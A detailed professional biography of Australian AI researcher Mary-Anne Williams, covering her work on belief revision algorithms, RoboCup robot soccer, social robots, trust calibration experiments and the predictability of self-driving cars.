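# Mary-Anne Williams: a professional biography

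## Education and early research on how computers change their beliefs

Mary-Anne Williams is an Australian artificial intelligence (AI) researcher whose work covers the logic of changing one's mind, robots and business innovation. In May 2026 Commonwealth Bank (2026) announced that it had appointed her as its first Chief AI Scientist, to lead a team of researchers in fields such as machine learning and AI security. She came to the bank from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), where she held the Michael J Crouch Chair in Innovation.

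Williams's first degree was in biochemistry and mathematics, with honours in computer science. Her UNSW CV also lists a Master of Science in computer science (1991) and a PhD in artificial intelligence from the University of Sydney (1994), but doesn't say which universities awarded the two earlier degrees. Her doctoral supervisor was the computer scientist Norman Foo, with whom she was still publishing in 2015. In 1995 her thesis won the Australasian Distinguished Doctoral Dissertation award, which CORE, the region's association for computing research and education, gives to the "best" PhD thesis in the field finalised that year. Much later, she earned a law degree from Edinburgh and took an executive course at Stanford.

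She had first worked outside computing. The Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography, *Professor Mary-Anne Williams*, mentions a job as an actuarial analyst with MLC Insurance in Sydney, a stay at Kent State University in 1985/86, and a post in the Department of Accounting and Finance at the University of New England. In 1990 she moved to the University of Newcastle, north of Sydney.

At Newcastle, Williams worked in the Department of Management rather than in computer science. Her 1995 logic papers give her address as the department's Information Systems Group, and by 2000 she was writing from a Business Technology Research Laboratory. She was therefore already working among management scholars 25 years before she took a chair in a business school. The Australian Research Council funded her research in logic, starting in 1996 with $170,000 for a project with Foo and the logician Pavlos Peppas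 on planning when requirements change. Two more grants, of $200,000 and $180,000, followed in 1997 and 1998 for work on incomplete and uncertain information. She spent part of a sabbatical in 2000 at Stanford and at IBM's research laboratories in New York.

### Belief revision and the AGM approach

New information often contradicts what a person or program already believes. Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should respond. *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field (Almeida and Casals, 2026), gives an example. A reasoner believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. It then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. It must give up one of its old beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. A program can't simply keep the contradictory beliefs, because in classical logic anything can be proved from a contradiction.

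The standard theory of belief change dates from 1985, when Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out what is now called the AGM approach, after their initials. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. This set can change in three ways. In an expansion, the reasoner adds a sentence and whatever follows from it. In a contraction, the reasoner withdraws a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. In a revision, the reasoner adds a sentence that may conflict with the old beliefs. A revision amounts to a contraction followed by an expansion, because the reasoner first withdraws the claim that the new sentence is false and then adds the sentence.

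AGM sets out rules that a rational revision should follow. For example, the reasoner must end up believing the news, and its beliefs must be consistent unless the news contradicts itself. If the news doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the reasoner should keep them all. These rules narrow the choice in a case like Pedro's but don't settle it, so the reasoner also needs some order of preference among beliefs.

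Epistemic entrenchment, which Gärdenfors and Makinson worked out in 1988, is one such order. It ranks beliefs by how reluctantly the reasoner would give each one up. A sentence can never rank above its own consequences, because giving up a consequence means giving up the sentence too, and "A and B" ranks exactly as high as the lower-ranked of A and B. The order determines a single way to revise beliefs. When the reasoner learns $a$, an old belief $b$ survives exactly when "not-$a$ or $b$" is more entrenched than "not-$a$".

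### Two practical problems

The AGM approach was complete as mathematics, but two problems made it impossible to implement directly as a computer program. Williams (1995), in *Iterated Theory Base Change*, set out to solve both while staying within the approach. First, an entrenchment order covers every sentence in the language, and there may be infinitely many, so a computer cannot store it. Second, an AGM revision starts from beliefs and an order but returns only beliefs, so the reasoner has no order to use for a second revision when more information arrives.

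Her answer to the storage problem was a short list. A *finite partial entrenchment ranking* is a function $B$ that gives each sentence in some finite set a number from 0 up to a maximum $O$, a definition that *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents* restates from her papers. A higher number marks a belief that the reasoner would give up more reluctantly. The numbers have to meet three conditions:

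- The sentences ranked strictly above a given sentence must not together imply it, unless it is a logical truth.
- A contradiction gets 0.
- Logical truths, and only those, get $O$.

The degree of a sentence that is not on the list is calculated as the highest rank $n$ at which the listed sentences ranked $n$ or above imply it. If the list does not imply the sentence, its degree is 0 and the reasoner does not believe it. A full entrenchment order can thus be generated from a few lines of data.

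A list might contain three beliefs: "penguins do not fly" with degree 3, "Tweety flies" with degree 2, and "it is raining" with degree 1. The first two together imply a belief that is not on the list, "Tweety is not a penguin". This belief has degree 2, the lower of their two degrees.

To handle repeated revisions, Williams made each revision produce a whole new ranking, a change she called a *transmutation*. *Determining Explanations using Transmutations* (Williams, Foo and colleagues, 1995) defines its input as a sentence $a$ and a number $i$ for how firmly the reasoner should hold $a$ from now on. The output is a new ranking in which $a$ has exactly degree $i$. If $i$ is above zero, the beliefs in the new ranking are those that an AGM revision would give, and if $i$ is zero, they are those that an AGM contraction would give. Since the output is also a ranking, the reasoner can revise it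 in the same way when more news arrives.

### Adjustment and conditionalization

Many transmutations meet that definition, because it fixes the new degree of $a$ but leaves much else open. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already supplied one, *conditionalization*, and Williams proposed another, which she named *adjustment*. Both are meant to change as little as possible, but they use different measures of change.

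The difference is easiest to see in Spohn's own setting, which ranks possible worlds (complete descriptions of how things might be), whereas Williams ranks sentences. Each world has a number that measures how implausible it is, and the worlds that the reasoner does not disbelieve have the number 0. Suppose the worlds in which the news is true have the numbers 2, 3 and 5, and those in which it is false have 0, 1 and 4. The reasoner now accepts the news with firmness 1.

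Conditionalization shifts every number in a group by the same amount, so the first group becomes 0, 1, 3 and the second 1, 2, 5. All six numbers change, but the gaps within each group stay the same. Adjustment changes a number only if it must, so it gives 0, 3, 5 and 1, 1, 4, with only two numbers changed. Williams, Foo and colleagues describe conditionalization as a relative minimal change and adjustment as an absolute one. Even here, adjustment loses some information. Two of the worlds in which the news is false used to differ in plausibility and are now tied, so later revisions can't take that difference into account. The definition of adjustment is also awkward to read. *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting* (online 2013) calls it "intricate" and translates it into possibility theory, a rival way of grading uncertainty, to simplify it.

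Williams, Foo and colleagues preferred adjustment because they wanted to define explanation. Spohn had proposed that $a$ is a reason for $b$ if raising the rank of $a$ would raise the rank of $b$. An AGM revision cannot test this, since it leaves ranks undetermined, but a transmutation can. In the Tweety ranking, raising "Tweety is a penguin" from 0 to 1 also raises "Tweety does not fly" to 1, so the first is a reason for the second. The best explanation of a fact is then the one that can raise the fact's rank furthest. They argued that such a test should disturb the background beliefs as little as possible, which adjustment does by construction. The argument is decent for explanation but weaker for ordinary revision, where people mostly care about which beliefs are left at the end.

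### The rain problem

If the computer is then told that Tweety is a penguin, standard adjustment keeps the largest top slice of the ranking that is consistent with this information. The slice from 3 up contains only "penguins do not fly", which is consistent with it. Extending the slice down to 2 adds "Tweety flies", and the three sentences contradict one another. Standard adjustment therefore discards everything ranked below 3, including the belief about rain.

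This result follows from the entrenchment condition given earlier, not from an error in the program. The belief that it is raining is kept only if "Tweety is not a penguin, or it is raining" has a higher degree than "Tweety is not a penguin". Both have degree 2, so the program removes the belief about rain when it is told that Tweety is a penguin, although the two are unrelated.

Williams acknowledged the objection in *SATEN* (2000), where she and Sims say the main shortcoming of adjustment is that it keeps a belief only where there is an explicit reason to keep it. One remedy within the method is for the user to write the independence of two beliefs into the ranking. For example, if the user puts "if Tweety is a penguin, it is raining" at rank 3, standard adjustment keeps the belief that it is raining. But hardly anyone would think of writing that sentence down, and the next piece of news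 might need a different one.

Her better reply was a second method, *maxi-adjustment*, which instead keeps a belief unless there is an explicit reason to remove it. It works down from the top rank, one rank at a time. At each rank it finds the smallest groups of beliefs that contradict the new information combined with the beliefs already kept from higher ranks, and it deletes every belief in those groups. In the example, it keeps "penguins do not fly" at rank 3 and "it is raining" at rank 1, and deletes only "Tweety flies" at rank 2, which is the belief most people would choose to remove.

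Maxi-adjustment is slow because it has to examine all the subsets of the beliefs at a rank to find the smallest conflicting groups, and 20 beliefs at one rank have more than a million subsets. Standard adjustment doesn't need this search and runs quickly. Williams eased the problem in two ways. She made the procedure an "anytime" algorithm, which gives a useful result even if it is stopped early and a better one the longer it runs. She also advised users to spread their beliefs over as many ranks as they could. With one belief per rank there are few subsets to search, but the user has to decide which belief in every pair matters more.

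### SATEN

SATEN was the program that put these ideas in front of users. Williams wrote it with Aidan Sims, also of Newcastle, and it ran in a web browser of the Netscape 4 era. The user typed in beliefs as logical formulas with a rank for each, and SATEN called on a theorem prover, also by Sims and Williams, to find out what followed from what. (Anyone who goes back to the paper should know that its whole-number ranks run the other way, with 1 for the most important beliefs.)

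SATEN had two functions, revision and extraction. Extraction recovered a consistent ranking of beliefs from an inconsistent one, which is useful for merging sources that disagree. To revise a ranking, SATEN added the new belief at a suitable rank, used extraction to get a consistent ranking from the result, and tidied up the numbers.

There were six strategies, and they differ most when several beliefs share a rank. For example, "penguins do not fly", "Tweety flies" and "Tweety is yellow" could all be at rank 2, with the rain still at rank 1, and the new information could again be that Tweety is a penguin.

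| Strategy | What it removes | Old beliefs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adjustment | Everything from the first conflicting rank down | None |
| Maxi-adjustment | At each rank, every belief that takes part in a conflict | Yellow, rain |
| Hybrid adjustment | As standard adjustment, but then restores what maxi-adjustment would keep | Yellow, rain |
| Global adjustment | The lowest-ranked beliefs in each conflict, searching all ranks at once | Yellow, rain |
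| Linear adjustment | Every belief at a conflicting rank | Rain |
| Quick adjustment | Just enough beliefs at each rank to end the conflict | Yellow, rain, and one of the two beliefs about flying |

Quick adjustment loses the least, but which belief about flying it keeps depends on the order in which the user typed them, and Williams and Sims themselves call its behaviour "somewhat ad hoc". Maxi-adjustment avoids this arbitrary choice by dropping both beliefs. Hybrid adjustment keeps about as much as maxi-adjustment and is somewhat faster on average, with the same worst case.

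One of the optional features, "nuclear revision", gave beliefs a half-life, so that any belief the user did not reinforce lost strength with each operation.

Williams and Sims gave no timings for SATEN. They wrote that even for simple propositional logic, its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of formulas, because the theorem prover's does, and that the time becomes linear if the user sticks to Horn clauses, a restricted form of "if these, then that" rule. The exponential growth limits the size of knowledge base SATEN could handle. Williams and Sims were more optimistic about where the ranks come from, and wrote that for most applications a ranking emerges naturally while people analyse and design the system. They supported this with guidelines and a reference to earlier work, but reported no trial with users. The source of the ranks seems the weakest point in the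 scheme, because every result above depends on numbers that someone has to supply.

Other researchers also used the methods. *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents*, also from 2000, used maxi-adjustment in software agents that filter information.

### Relevance and the later papers

Williams never stopped working on belief revision, even after 2002, when she also had a robot soccer team. In 2001 she edited the collection *Frontiers in Belief Revision* with the philosopher Hans Rott. UNSW's *Professor Mary-Anne Williams* lists a run of papers from 2015 to 2024, nearly all with Peppas and several with Theofanis Aravanis. Much of this work returns to the problem of the rain.

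This work starts from the logician Rohit Parikh's rule that if a reasoner's beliefs divide into two parts with no vocabulary in common, new information about one part should not change the other. Beliefs about Tweety and about the weather divide this way, and standard adjustment breaks the rule. AGM's rules allow this, so Parikh's has to be added to them. Peppas, Williams, Foo and Samir Chopra published "Relevance in belief revision" in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. In 2019, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams gave, in the words of their title, a full characterization of Parikh's rule.

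A year later the same three reported that Parikh's rules conflict with the best-known rules for repeated revision, which Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl had proposed in the 1990s. Each set looks reasonable by itself, but a reasoner cannot always obey both. This is awkward for Williams's own research, because she had wanted revisions that could follow one another indefinitely and had built maxi-adjustment to leave unrelated beliefs unchanged.

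In the most recent of these papers, from 2024, Williams, Peppas and Grigoris Antoniou return to the practical question of 1995. They concede that belief revision has had limited success in working systems, partly because specifying a revision method takes so much data. They propose a family of methods that are compact enough to write down. These generalise an older method, Dalal's operator, which ranks possible situations by how many basic facts separate them from what the reasoner believed before.

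Almeida and Casals, writing in August 2026, see the field in much the same way. They describe a remaining gap between theory and implementation. In discussing it, they cite Williams on the lack of guidance about where a preference order should come from, the lack of advice about algorithms and data structures, and approximations that make revision feasible but may weaken its guarantees. They also list her 1998 survey of belief revision systems among the field's reviews. They note that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They think the theory is now mature enough, and small devices powerful enough, for real agents to start using it.

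## Robots and the Magic Lab at the University of Technology Sydney

Williams began working with robots through Sony's AIBO, a small robot dog. While still at Newcastle, she obtained a set of AIBOs to run her belief revision algorithms, on the condition that they compete in the 2002 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, in Fukuoka, Japan.

The team, called the NUbots, had less than four months to prepare and finished third. Its members came from business, computer science, electrical engineering and mathematics. *When NUbots Attack!* (Chalup, Creek and colleagues, 2002), a report that Williams co-wrote, explains how the software worked. An AIBO's single camera, at the end of its snout, delivered 25 frames a second. For each frame, the program sorted the pixels by colour and joined neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs. A blob of the right colour counted as a possible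 ball if it was at least four pixels wide and high. One camera can't measure depth, so the program worked out the distance from the blob's size and the ball's known size. It then estimated where everything was on the field, chose a behaviour and sent commands to the legs.

This went wrong quite often. In Fukuoka the program mistook parts of the background for the green of the beacons, the coloured markers that helped a robot find its position. This was partly because the stands had green seats. In one test image the program placed the goal nearer than the ball, which was impossible.

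To smooth out such errors, the team used a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for combining measurements of different quality. Suppose a robot's record of its own steps puts it 100 cm from the goal, with a typical error of 20 cm, while its camera puts it at 130 cm, with a typical error of 10 cm. The filter weights each figure by one over the square of its error, so the camera's figure counts four times as much. The combined estimate is 124 cm, with a typical error of about 9 cm. This differs from the belief change Williams had worked on, in which at least one of two conflicting beliefs in a ranking has to be given up, because the filter's estimate draws on both measurements.

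### The move to UTS

Williams moved to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) most likely in late 2002. The NUbots report, written after the competition, still lists her at Newcastle, but Williams (2019) gives 2003 as the first year in which the Sydney team, UTS Unleashed!, competed. The 2002 founding date for her lab at UTS is based mainly on her statement in UNSW BusinessThink's *Mary-Anne Williams* that she spent 18 years as its founder and director before taking the UNSW chair in 2020. CIO Australia's *Inside the 'Magic Lab' where robots learn how to manipulate our emotions*, a 2017 article, also dates robotics research at UTS to 2002. The lab's formal name changed at some point from the Innovation and Technology Research Laboratory to the Innovation and Enterprise Research Laboratory, but most people called it the Magic Lab.

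At least one member of the Newcastle group went with Williams to UTS. Christopher Stanton was a bored software engineer when he asked at Newcastle in late 2001 about doing AI research. Williams introduced him to robot soccer and then offered him a doctoral place at UTS, where he led the team's programmers.

UTS Unleashed! had early success, winning the league's scientific challenges in 2004 and reaching the final in Lisbon against a joint team from four German universities. According to the German engineers' association VDI, in *Vierbeinige Sony-Roboterhunde beim RoboCup erfolgreich* (2004), the Sydney team scored within seconds but lost 5–3. Williams says the team was runner-up again in 2008 and was the first in its league to program robots to dodge and dribble. By the time of Robohub's interview, *Knowledge engineering with Mary-Anne Williams* (2012), she had led seven soccer teams and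 was also coaching the Karachi Koalas, which played in simulation.

Besides robots, the lab studied how organisations adopt new technology, and its partners included IBM, Google, Samsung, Sony and Denmark's national bank. During study leave in 2005, Williams worked in Copenhagen on a treasury management system that the bank supported. From 2011 she was an investigator on a project about how householders respond to data from smart water meters.

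Her longest-standing collaborator was Peter Gärdenfors, the G in AGM. UNSW lists four Australian Research Council grants between 2002 and 2018 on which he was a partner, worth $1.24 million in all. The first funded research on how software agents can come to give shared concepts the same meaning. By her count, Williams has supervised 27 research students to completion over her career, on subjects from belief revision to robot motion and privacy. One of them, Benjamin Johnston, won his university's award for the best doctoral dissertation in 2011 and then co-supervised many of her later students.

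### What a robot's symbols refer to

Soccer exposed a gap in the logic, which did not explain how a machine's internal symbols come to refer to things in the world. Philosophers and computer scientists had been arguing over this question, known as the symbol grounding problem, since the 1990s. A program can work out what follows from the belief "Tweety flies" without any connection to a bird, but a robot that believes "the ball is ahead" needs a ball to be there.

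The problem matters for belief revision because the AGM rules require the reasoner to end up believing the news. That requirement is sensible when a careful user types the news in, but less so when it comes from a camera pointed at green seats. Williams's transmutations help a little, because they let the reasoner accept news with a low degree of firmness. But somebody has to choose the degree, and a good choice depends on how accurate the camera's reports are.

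In *Grounding Oriented Design*, the thesis he wrote under Williams, Stanton (2007) describes the difficulty in practical terms. The soccer robots sometimes detected balls that did not exist and sometimes missed a ball in plain view. He was surprised that many of the programs could play without any representation of a goal being scored. Stanton calls a robot grounded if its representation faithfully reflects the aspects of the world that matter to its task. Most researchers, he writes, wanted machines that would ground their own symbols, but he thought the debate had overlooked that every working robot already had grounded symbols, because human programmers had supplied the links by hand, case by case.

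His thesis tries to make that handiwork systematic. The designer breaks a task into skills and then asks what could go wrong at each step. To kick a goal, a robot has to find the ball, get to it, aim and kick. It may fail to find the ball, lose it on the way or fall over, so it needs a way to detect each failure and a next step. Getting up after a fall is useful in many tasks, so the designer makes it a separate skill.

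In 2009 Williams published a "grounding framework" in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. Her co-authors were Stanton, Karol (another member of the soccer team), Gärdenfors and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". The framework consists of four questions about any representation: what it represents, why, how, and how well. For an AIBO's representation of a ball, the answers might be that it represents the ball's position, the robot needs this to kick, the position is worked out from a blob of colour, and it is right in some measurable share of frames. The framework is meant to help evaluate one system, compare several, and guide the design of new ones.

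In *A Formal Framework for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Johnston and Williams (2009) complained that much of the literature relied on intuition and unfalsifiable claims. They instead sorted systems into six classes, based on what different schools of thought believe intelligence requires of a representation.

Both frameworks describe and compare systems, but neither gives a robot a way to ground a new symbol by itself. The "how well" question is the most useful of the four because it turns a philosophical dispute into something measurable. But answering it requires a judge who already knows the right answer, such as where the ball is. That is easy on a soccer field and much harder in a shopping centre, where the robot has to work out what a stranger wants.

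### The case for social robots

By the 2010s Williams had turned to social robots, which are built to interact with people. She was program chair of the International Conference on Social Robotics in 2012, and the lab had acquired a PR2, a large two-armed research robot. In 2017 she told CIO Australia that AI had concentrated on solving problems, and that machines living among people would also need emotional and social intelligence. She defined emotional intelligence as self-awareness and an understanding of one's effect on others. Social intelligence covers interaction and cooperation, including getting people to help with things the robot can't do alone.

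Her example was a mail robot that has a letter for you, passes you in the corridor while you are having coffee with somebody, and carries on to your empty office. She said this would be close to unforgivable from a person, and that a robot that can only solve problems is "behaving like a classical psychopath".

The example doesn't quite support this memorable line. The robot could be fixed with face recognition and a rule to hand over the letter when it meets the addressee, neither of which is emotional intelligence. Her argument about physical limits is better. A robot that can't open a door needs someone to open it, and a robot vacuum cleaner can't clean the carpet until the children have picked up their toys. The robot then has to attract attention, explain the problem and persuade somebody to act. Williams suggested that the vacuum cleaner could make a game of tidying up.

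One worry is that a robot that is good at persuading children to tidy up would also be good at persuading shoppers to spend. It works for whoever owns it, and it asks for sympathy although it may have no feelings. The article goes further than Williams and describes robots that will "manipulate us into assisting them". Williams spoke of persuasion, which she said requires the robot to communicate what the problem is. That requirement is a reasonable place to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation, since people can refuse a request when they know its purpose, but it doesn't cover a robot that states a true purpose and also uses charm. Among her students, Sidra Alam wrote a thesis on persuasive robot behaviour and Suman Ojha wrote one on building ethics into a robot's decisions.

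Privacy is a harder conflict, because a robot has to know something about you to be considerate. Williams said people don't want to spend their lives telling every device what they like, so designers have to balance good service against intrusion. She pointed out that you will meet some robots only once, and asked, "Do you want them all to know who you are?" She did not offer an answer, but the lab ran experiments on the question. One from 2017 was titled "Embodiment, privacy and social robots: May I remember you?", and another, from 2018, tested how a robot's openness about privacy affects how people experience it.

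Care is another difficult area. The lab expected its robots to help in hospitals, among other settings. A robot that people warm to could make it easier for a hospital or a family to use a machine in place of a nurse or a daughter. In all of Williams's examples, robots work alongside people, but the buyer of a robot decides whether those people remain involved.

### Chip, Pepper and Commonwealth Bank

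Williams thought these questions had to be studied with real robots in real places, and said philosophers ask more interesting questions about robots once they have worked with one. The lab's researchers sometimes worked without robots, putting on robot costumes and greeting members of the public with high-fives and hugs to see how they would react.

The lab's best-known public robot was Chip, which belonged to Commonwealth Bank. The bank and the property company Stockland took delivery of Chip in 2016, ten years before the bank appointed Williams its Chief AI Scientist. Chip was a humanoid REEM robot made by PAL Robotics in Spain, and the Australian Research Council's *Creating next generation social robots* calls it the only one of its kind in the Southern Hemisphere. Williams's doctoral students ran experiments with Chip and bank customers in the bank's Innovation Lab. The partners wanted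 to learn how people treat a robot in a retail setting. The bank also hoped to help its business customers see how such robots might disrupt them, and to identify ethical and legal problems early.

Chip was part of a longer relationship between the bank and Williams. The bank topped up the scholarships of at least two of her doctoral students, one of whom later joined it as a senior data scientist. Another former student, Xun Wang, co-authored the lab's privacy experiments and went on to lead the bank's social robotics programme. When the bank hired Williams in 2026, it had therefore known her work firsthand for about a decade.

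In 2017 the lab also received two Peppers, child-sized humanoid robots from SoftBank Robotics with tablets on their chests. Williams predicted that social robots would affect every industry and would be "inexpensive and do everything". But the Peppers' arm motors overheated quickly under any weight, and their processors took more than three seconds to recognise an object without outside help.

### The 2019 title

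The Peppers were for RoboCup@Home, RoboCup's league for household robots. UTS Unleashed! entered the Social Standard Platform, a division in which every team programs the same model of robot, so teams compete on software. According to RoboCup, the team finished second to AUPAIR in 2017 and to a team from Bielefeld in 2018, then won in 2019, ahead of the University of Chile.

In 2019, after finishing second twice, UTS won one of the three divisions of the international @Home league, as one of six teams using Pepper. Two sources slightly overstate this result. Williams's UNSW profile calls it the "Social Robotics World Championships", and EducationCareer's *Big success for local bot* reports it as first place in the whole league.

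In the final, each team had ten minutes for a demonstration and five for the judges' questions. According to Cabrera's *#RoboCup2019 @Home finals* (2019), the UTS robot talked with the "owner of the house" and then searched the house for the owner's daughter.

The team spent much of its preparation making the robot robust. All the code could run on the Pepper itself, and the robot used faster outside computers only when the wireless network allowed. For speech recognition, it sent audio to Google's service if it had a connection and otherwise used a simpler program on board.

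The rest of the approach was close to what Williams had described in 2017, with the robot getting people to do what it could not. This required designers to think carefully about how people behave, but it didn't require anything like emotion in the robot. In a test set in a restaurant, Pepper had to find customers who were waving for service. It waved both arms as an example, since people tended to copy it and a two-armed wave is easier to detect. It couldn't pick up a tray, so it held out its arms and asked someone to put the tray on them. Between orders, it asked the barman to take the tray away so that its motors could cool.

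### Experiments on trust

A robot that relies on people's cooperation also needs them to trust it to the right degree, so that they neither follow bad advice nor ignore good advice. Sarita Herse, a psychology graduate whose doctorate Williams supervised, studied this problem. In *Using Trust to Determine User Decision Making & Task Outcome* (2021), Herse, Vitale and colleagues, with Williams as last author, looked for a way to measure trust from people's behaviour, because their questionnaire answers may not match it.

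They adapted the trust game from economics. In the usual version, one player hands some money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. The amount handed over is a measure of trust. In the adapted version, described in TAS Library's *Adapted trust game*, participants risked their time instead of money. Two pilot studies settled the design, and in a third study people worked on easy and hard versions of a task with help from an artificial agent.

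People's initial trust in the agent predicted how well they did on the task. The effect of the agent's assistance depended on how hard the task was. With correct assistance, people did about as well on the hard task as they did on the easy one without any. That is a large benefit, but in practice users often can't tell whether the advice is correct. The trust result also doesn't show that trust affected performance, since people who trusted the agent at the start may have differed in other ways.

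A follow-up by Herse, Vitale and Williams, first published in 2022, varied the agent's features, the extra things it does around a recommendation. People changed their minds to follow the agent more often when the items were hard. The features affected trust, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the feature and the difficulty of the task, so designers can't assume that adding a warning will help.

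In *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, Herse, Vitale and Williams (2024) asked whether an agent could choose the right feature at the right moment. Before each choice, the agent could show a disclaimer, ask the person for more information, or do nothing extra. It couldn't observe trust directly, so it kept a probability for each level of trust and updated these probabilities based on what the person did. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

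In an example with invented numbers, the agent starts with an estimate of 50% for the chance that the person trusts it too much. People who trust it too much accept 90% of its recommendations, and the others accept 60%. If the person accepts one, the estimate rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. After a second acceptance it is about 69%, and the agent may give a disclaimer.

Herse, Vitale and Williams compared this adaptive agent with one that picked features at random and one that had no extra features. The adaptive agent gave the most accurate results, followed by the agent with no extra features and then the random one, so badly timed warnings were worse than none. However, the 2024 comparison used simulated users, and real people may not adjust their trust as the model assumes.

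## Law, Stanford and professional honours

Williams studied law while running the Magic Lab at UTS. UNSW lists a fellowship from the University of Edinburgh's law school, held from 2006 to 2008, and a Master of Laws from Edinburgh in innovation, law and technology, completed in 2008. The dates suggest that the fellowship and the degree were connected. A Master of Laws is a postgraduate academic degree that doesn't by itself license anyone to practise, and Williams used hers for research.

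Her work with robots gave her practical reasons to care about law. A robot that remembers people collects their personal data, and one that moves among them can injure them. Two of her doctoral students later wrote theses on privacy: Shan Chen (2014) on managing personal information, and Srinivas Madhisetty (2019) on photos and videos in social media.

### The Stanford connection

Williams was a fellow at CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, meaning the use of computing in law. Short biographies tend to call her only a fellow of Stanford University, which suggests a position in the university at large. Commonwealth Bank did so when it announced her appointment in 2026, as did STEM Women, an Australian directory of women in science and technology.

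The law school and the school of engineering run CodeX jointly. According to Stanford Law School's *FutureLaw Conference Celebrates CodeX's 20 Years of Legal-Tech Leadership*, its founders included Roland Vogl of the law school, who still directs it, and the computer scientist Michael Genesereth. The centre does research and tries to get working tools to lawyers and the public. About 400 people came to its 2025 hackathon, where the winning team built a program that helps small businesses find government contracts and draft bids. Williams spoke at FutureLaw, CodeX's annual conference, in 2021 and 2025.

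According to Stanford Law School's *CodeX Fellowship/FAQs*, CodeX offers paid, full-time residential fellowships and unpaid non-residential ones. Stanford University's *Residential Fellow, CodeX, Stanford Law School*, an advertisement for 2025–26, offered $70,000 to $72,000 a year for one to two years at the law school. Residential fellows work on the centre's projects, start their own and bring in outside speakers. Williams's fellowship was almost certainly unpaid, because she was directing a laboratory in Sydney when CodeX appointed her in 2009.

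Sources disagree on whether she is still a CodeX fellow. Stanford was calling her "affiliated faculty" by October 2015, and a Stanford conference biography from 2018 used that title while also mentioning the 2009 fellowship. In its biography for the 2025 conference, Stanford wrote "Since 2009 as a CodeX Fellow and now Affiliate". UNSW's profile, updated since she joined the bank, still lists her as a "CodeX Fellow". Stanford's wording should count for more on its own titles, so the safest description is that CodeX made her a fellow in 2009 and that she was an affiliate by 2025.

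"Affiliated faculty" doesn't mean she was a Stanford professor either. Harry Surden, her co-author on self-driving cars, had the same label in 2015, when he was a professor at the University of Colorado. Stanford Law School's *codex people* still lists him as an affiliate and gives his Colorado post.

In 2016 Williams took the Stanford Executive Program, a course for senior managers at Stanford's Graduate School of Business that is unrelated to CodeX. UNSW lists it under her qualifications, just above her law degree and doctorate, where a reader could easily mistake it for another postgraduate degree.

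### Self-driving cars and the people around them

Williams's main legal work came out of this connection. Surden, a former CodeX fellow, presented an early version at the centre in October 2015, and Stanford Law School's *Baby, You Can Drive My Car* (2015) summarises the presentation. The two also took the work to a robot law conference in 2016, under the title quoted in University of Miami School of Law's *Harry Surden and Mary-Anne Williams on 'Autonomous Vehicles, Predictability, and Law'*. The finished article appeared in the *Cardozo Law Review* later that year, and they wrote a companion paper, "How Self-Driving Cars Work".

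In *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Surden and Williams took up the everyday question of whether people near a self-driving car can tell what it is about to do. Most writing on the ethics of self-driving cars at the time was about what the car should do in an emergency, for instance when it can only choose whom to hit.

They start from machines that people already live with. Some, such as ordinary cars, can go almost anywhere, but a person controls them. Others, such as elevators, are controlled by computers but can hardly go anywhere. People can broadly predict what both kinds will do. A self-driving car is new because a computer controls it and it can move freely.

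People predict one another's behaviour using what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking or likely to do, partly by extrapolating from one's own mind. A pedestrian who sees a driver look up and slow down concludes, without conscious thought, that it is safe to cross. Surden and Williams argue that this ability probably prevents a great deal of physical harm, and that the law has taken it for granted.

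A self-driving car has no driver for pedestrians to read. Its software identifies objects with machine learning and plans a route, but pedestrians can't see any of this. Surden and Williams call the problem *technological opacity*, which Surden defined in his talk as the inability to know a system's internal state or to understand why it acts as it does. They conclude that the cars may be harder to predict than human drivers, and consider how the law could encourage more predictable designs. Surden discussed one possibility, a car that communicates its internal state and planned actions to the people around it.

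A pedestrian in front of a self-driving car can't see its brake lights, and if the car is slowing down, it may be doing so for some other reason. This example is a better answer to the obvious objection that cars already have turn signals than one given in the comments under *the predictability problem with self driving cars* (2016), an article on the paper by the technology site Hackaday. That comment said signals won't help if the self-driving car in front slams on its brakes, but the brake lights would come on, and human drivers also brake without warning.

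The weaker step in the argument is the one from opacity to unpredictability. People can predict what an elevator will do, though hardly any of them know what its controller is doing. Surden and Williams's own comparison therefore points to a second remedy, which is to restrict the car's behaviour and leave its inner workings hidden. If a self-driving car always stopped for anyone waiting at a crossing, people would learn this within weeks and could rely on it more than on a human driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone. The drawback is that people who know a car will always stop can walk out in front of it whenever they like. Simple rules also soon become inadequate in places such as roadworks, where drivers negotiate with one another and a signal of intent would be more useful.

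Surden told the CodeX audience that experts expected self-driving cars to cut accidents by 30% to 80%, and that human error caused about 90% of accidents. Even at the low end of that range, confusion about what the cars would do next would have to cause more than 30 new accidents for every 100 that happen now to make the roads more dangerous overall. But the total doesn't show who would be hurt. Passengers would get much of the benefit, while unprotected pedestrians and cyclists would have to cope with the confusion.

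Surden and Williams say only "may be less predictable", which researchers could test by showing people both kinds of car and counting how often they guess the next move correctly. The case for involving the law is fairly strong whatever the result. If each manufacturer invented its own light to mean "I have seen you", pedestrians would have to learn them all, and a mistake could be fatal. A regulator can standardise the signal, as with traffic lights.

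The article raised the question of blame. Courts consider what each party to an accident intended and should have known, and it isn't clear how they should apply these standards to an algorithm. A light on the front of the car doesn't help much, because a court needs to know afterwards why the car acted as it did.

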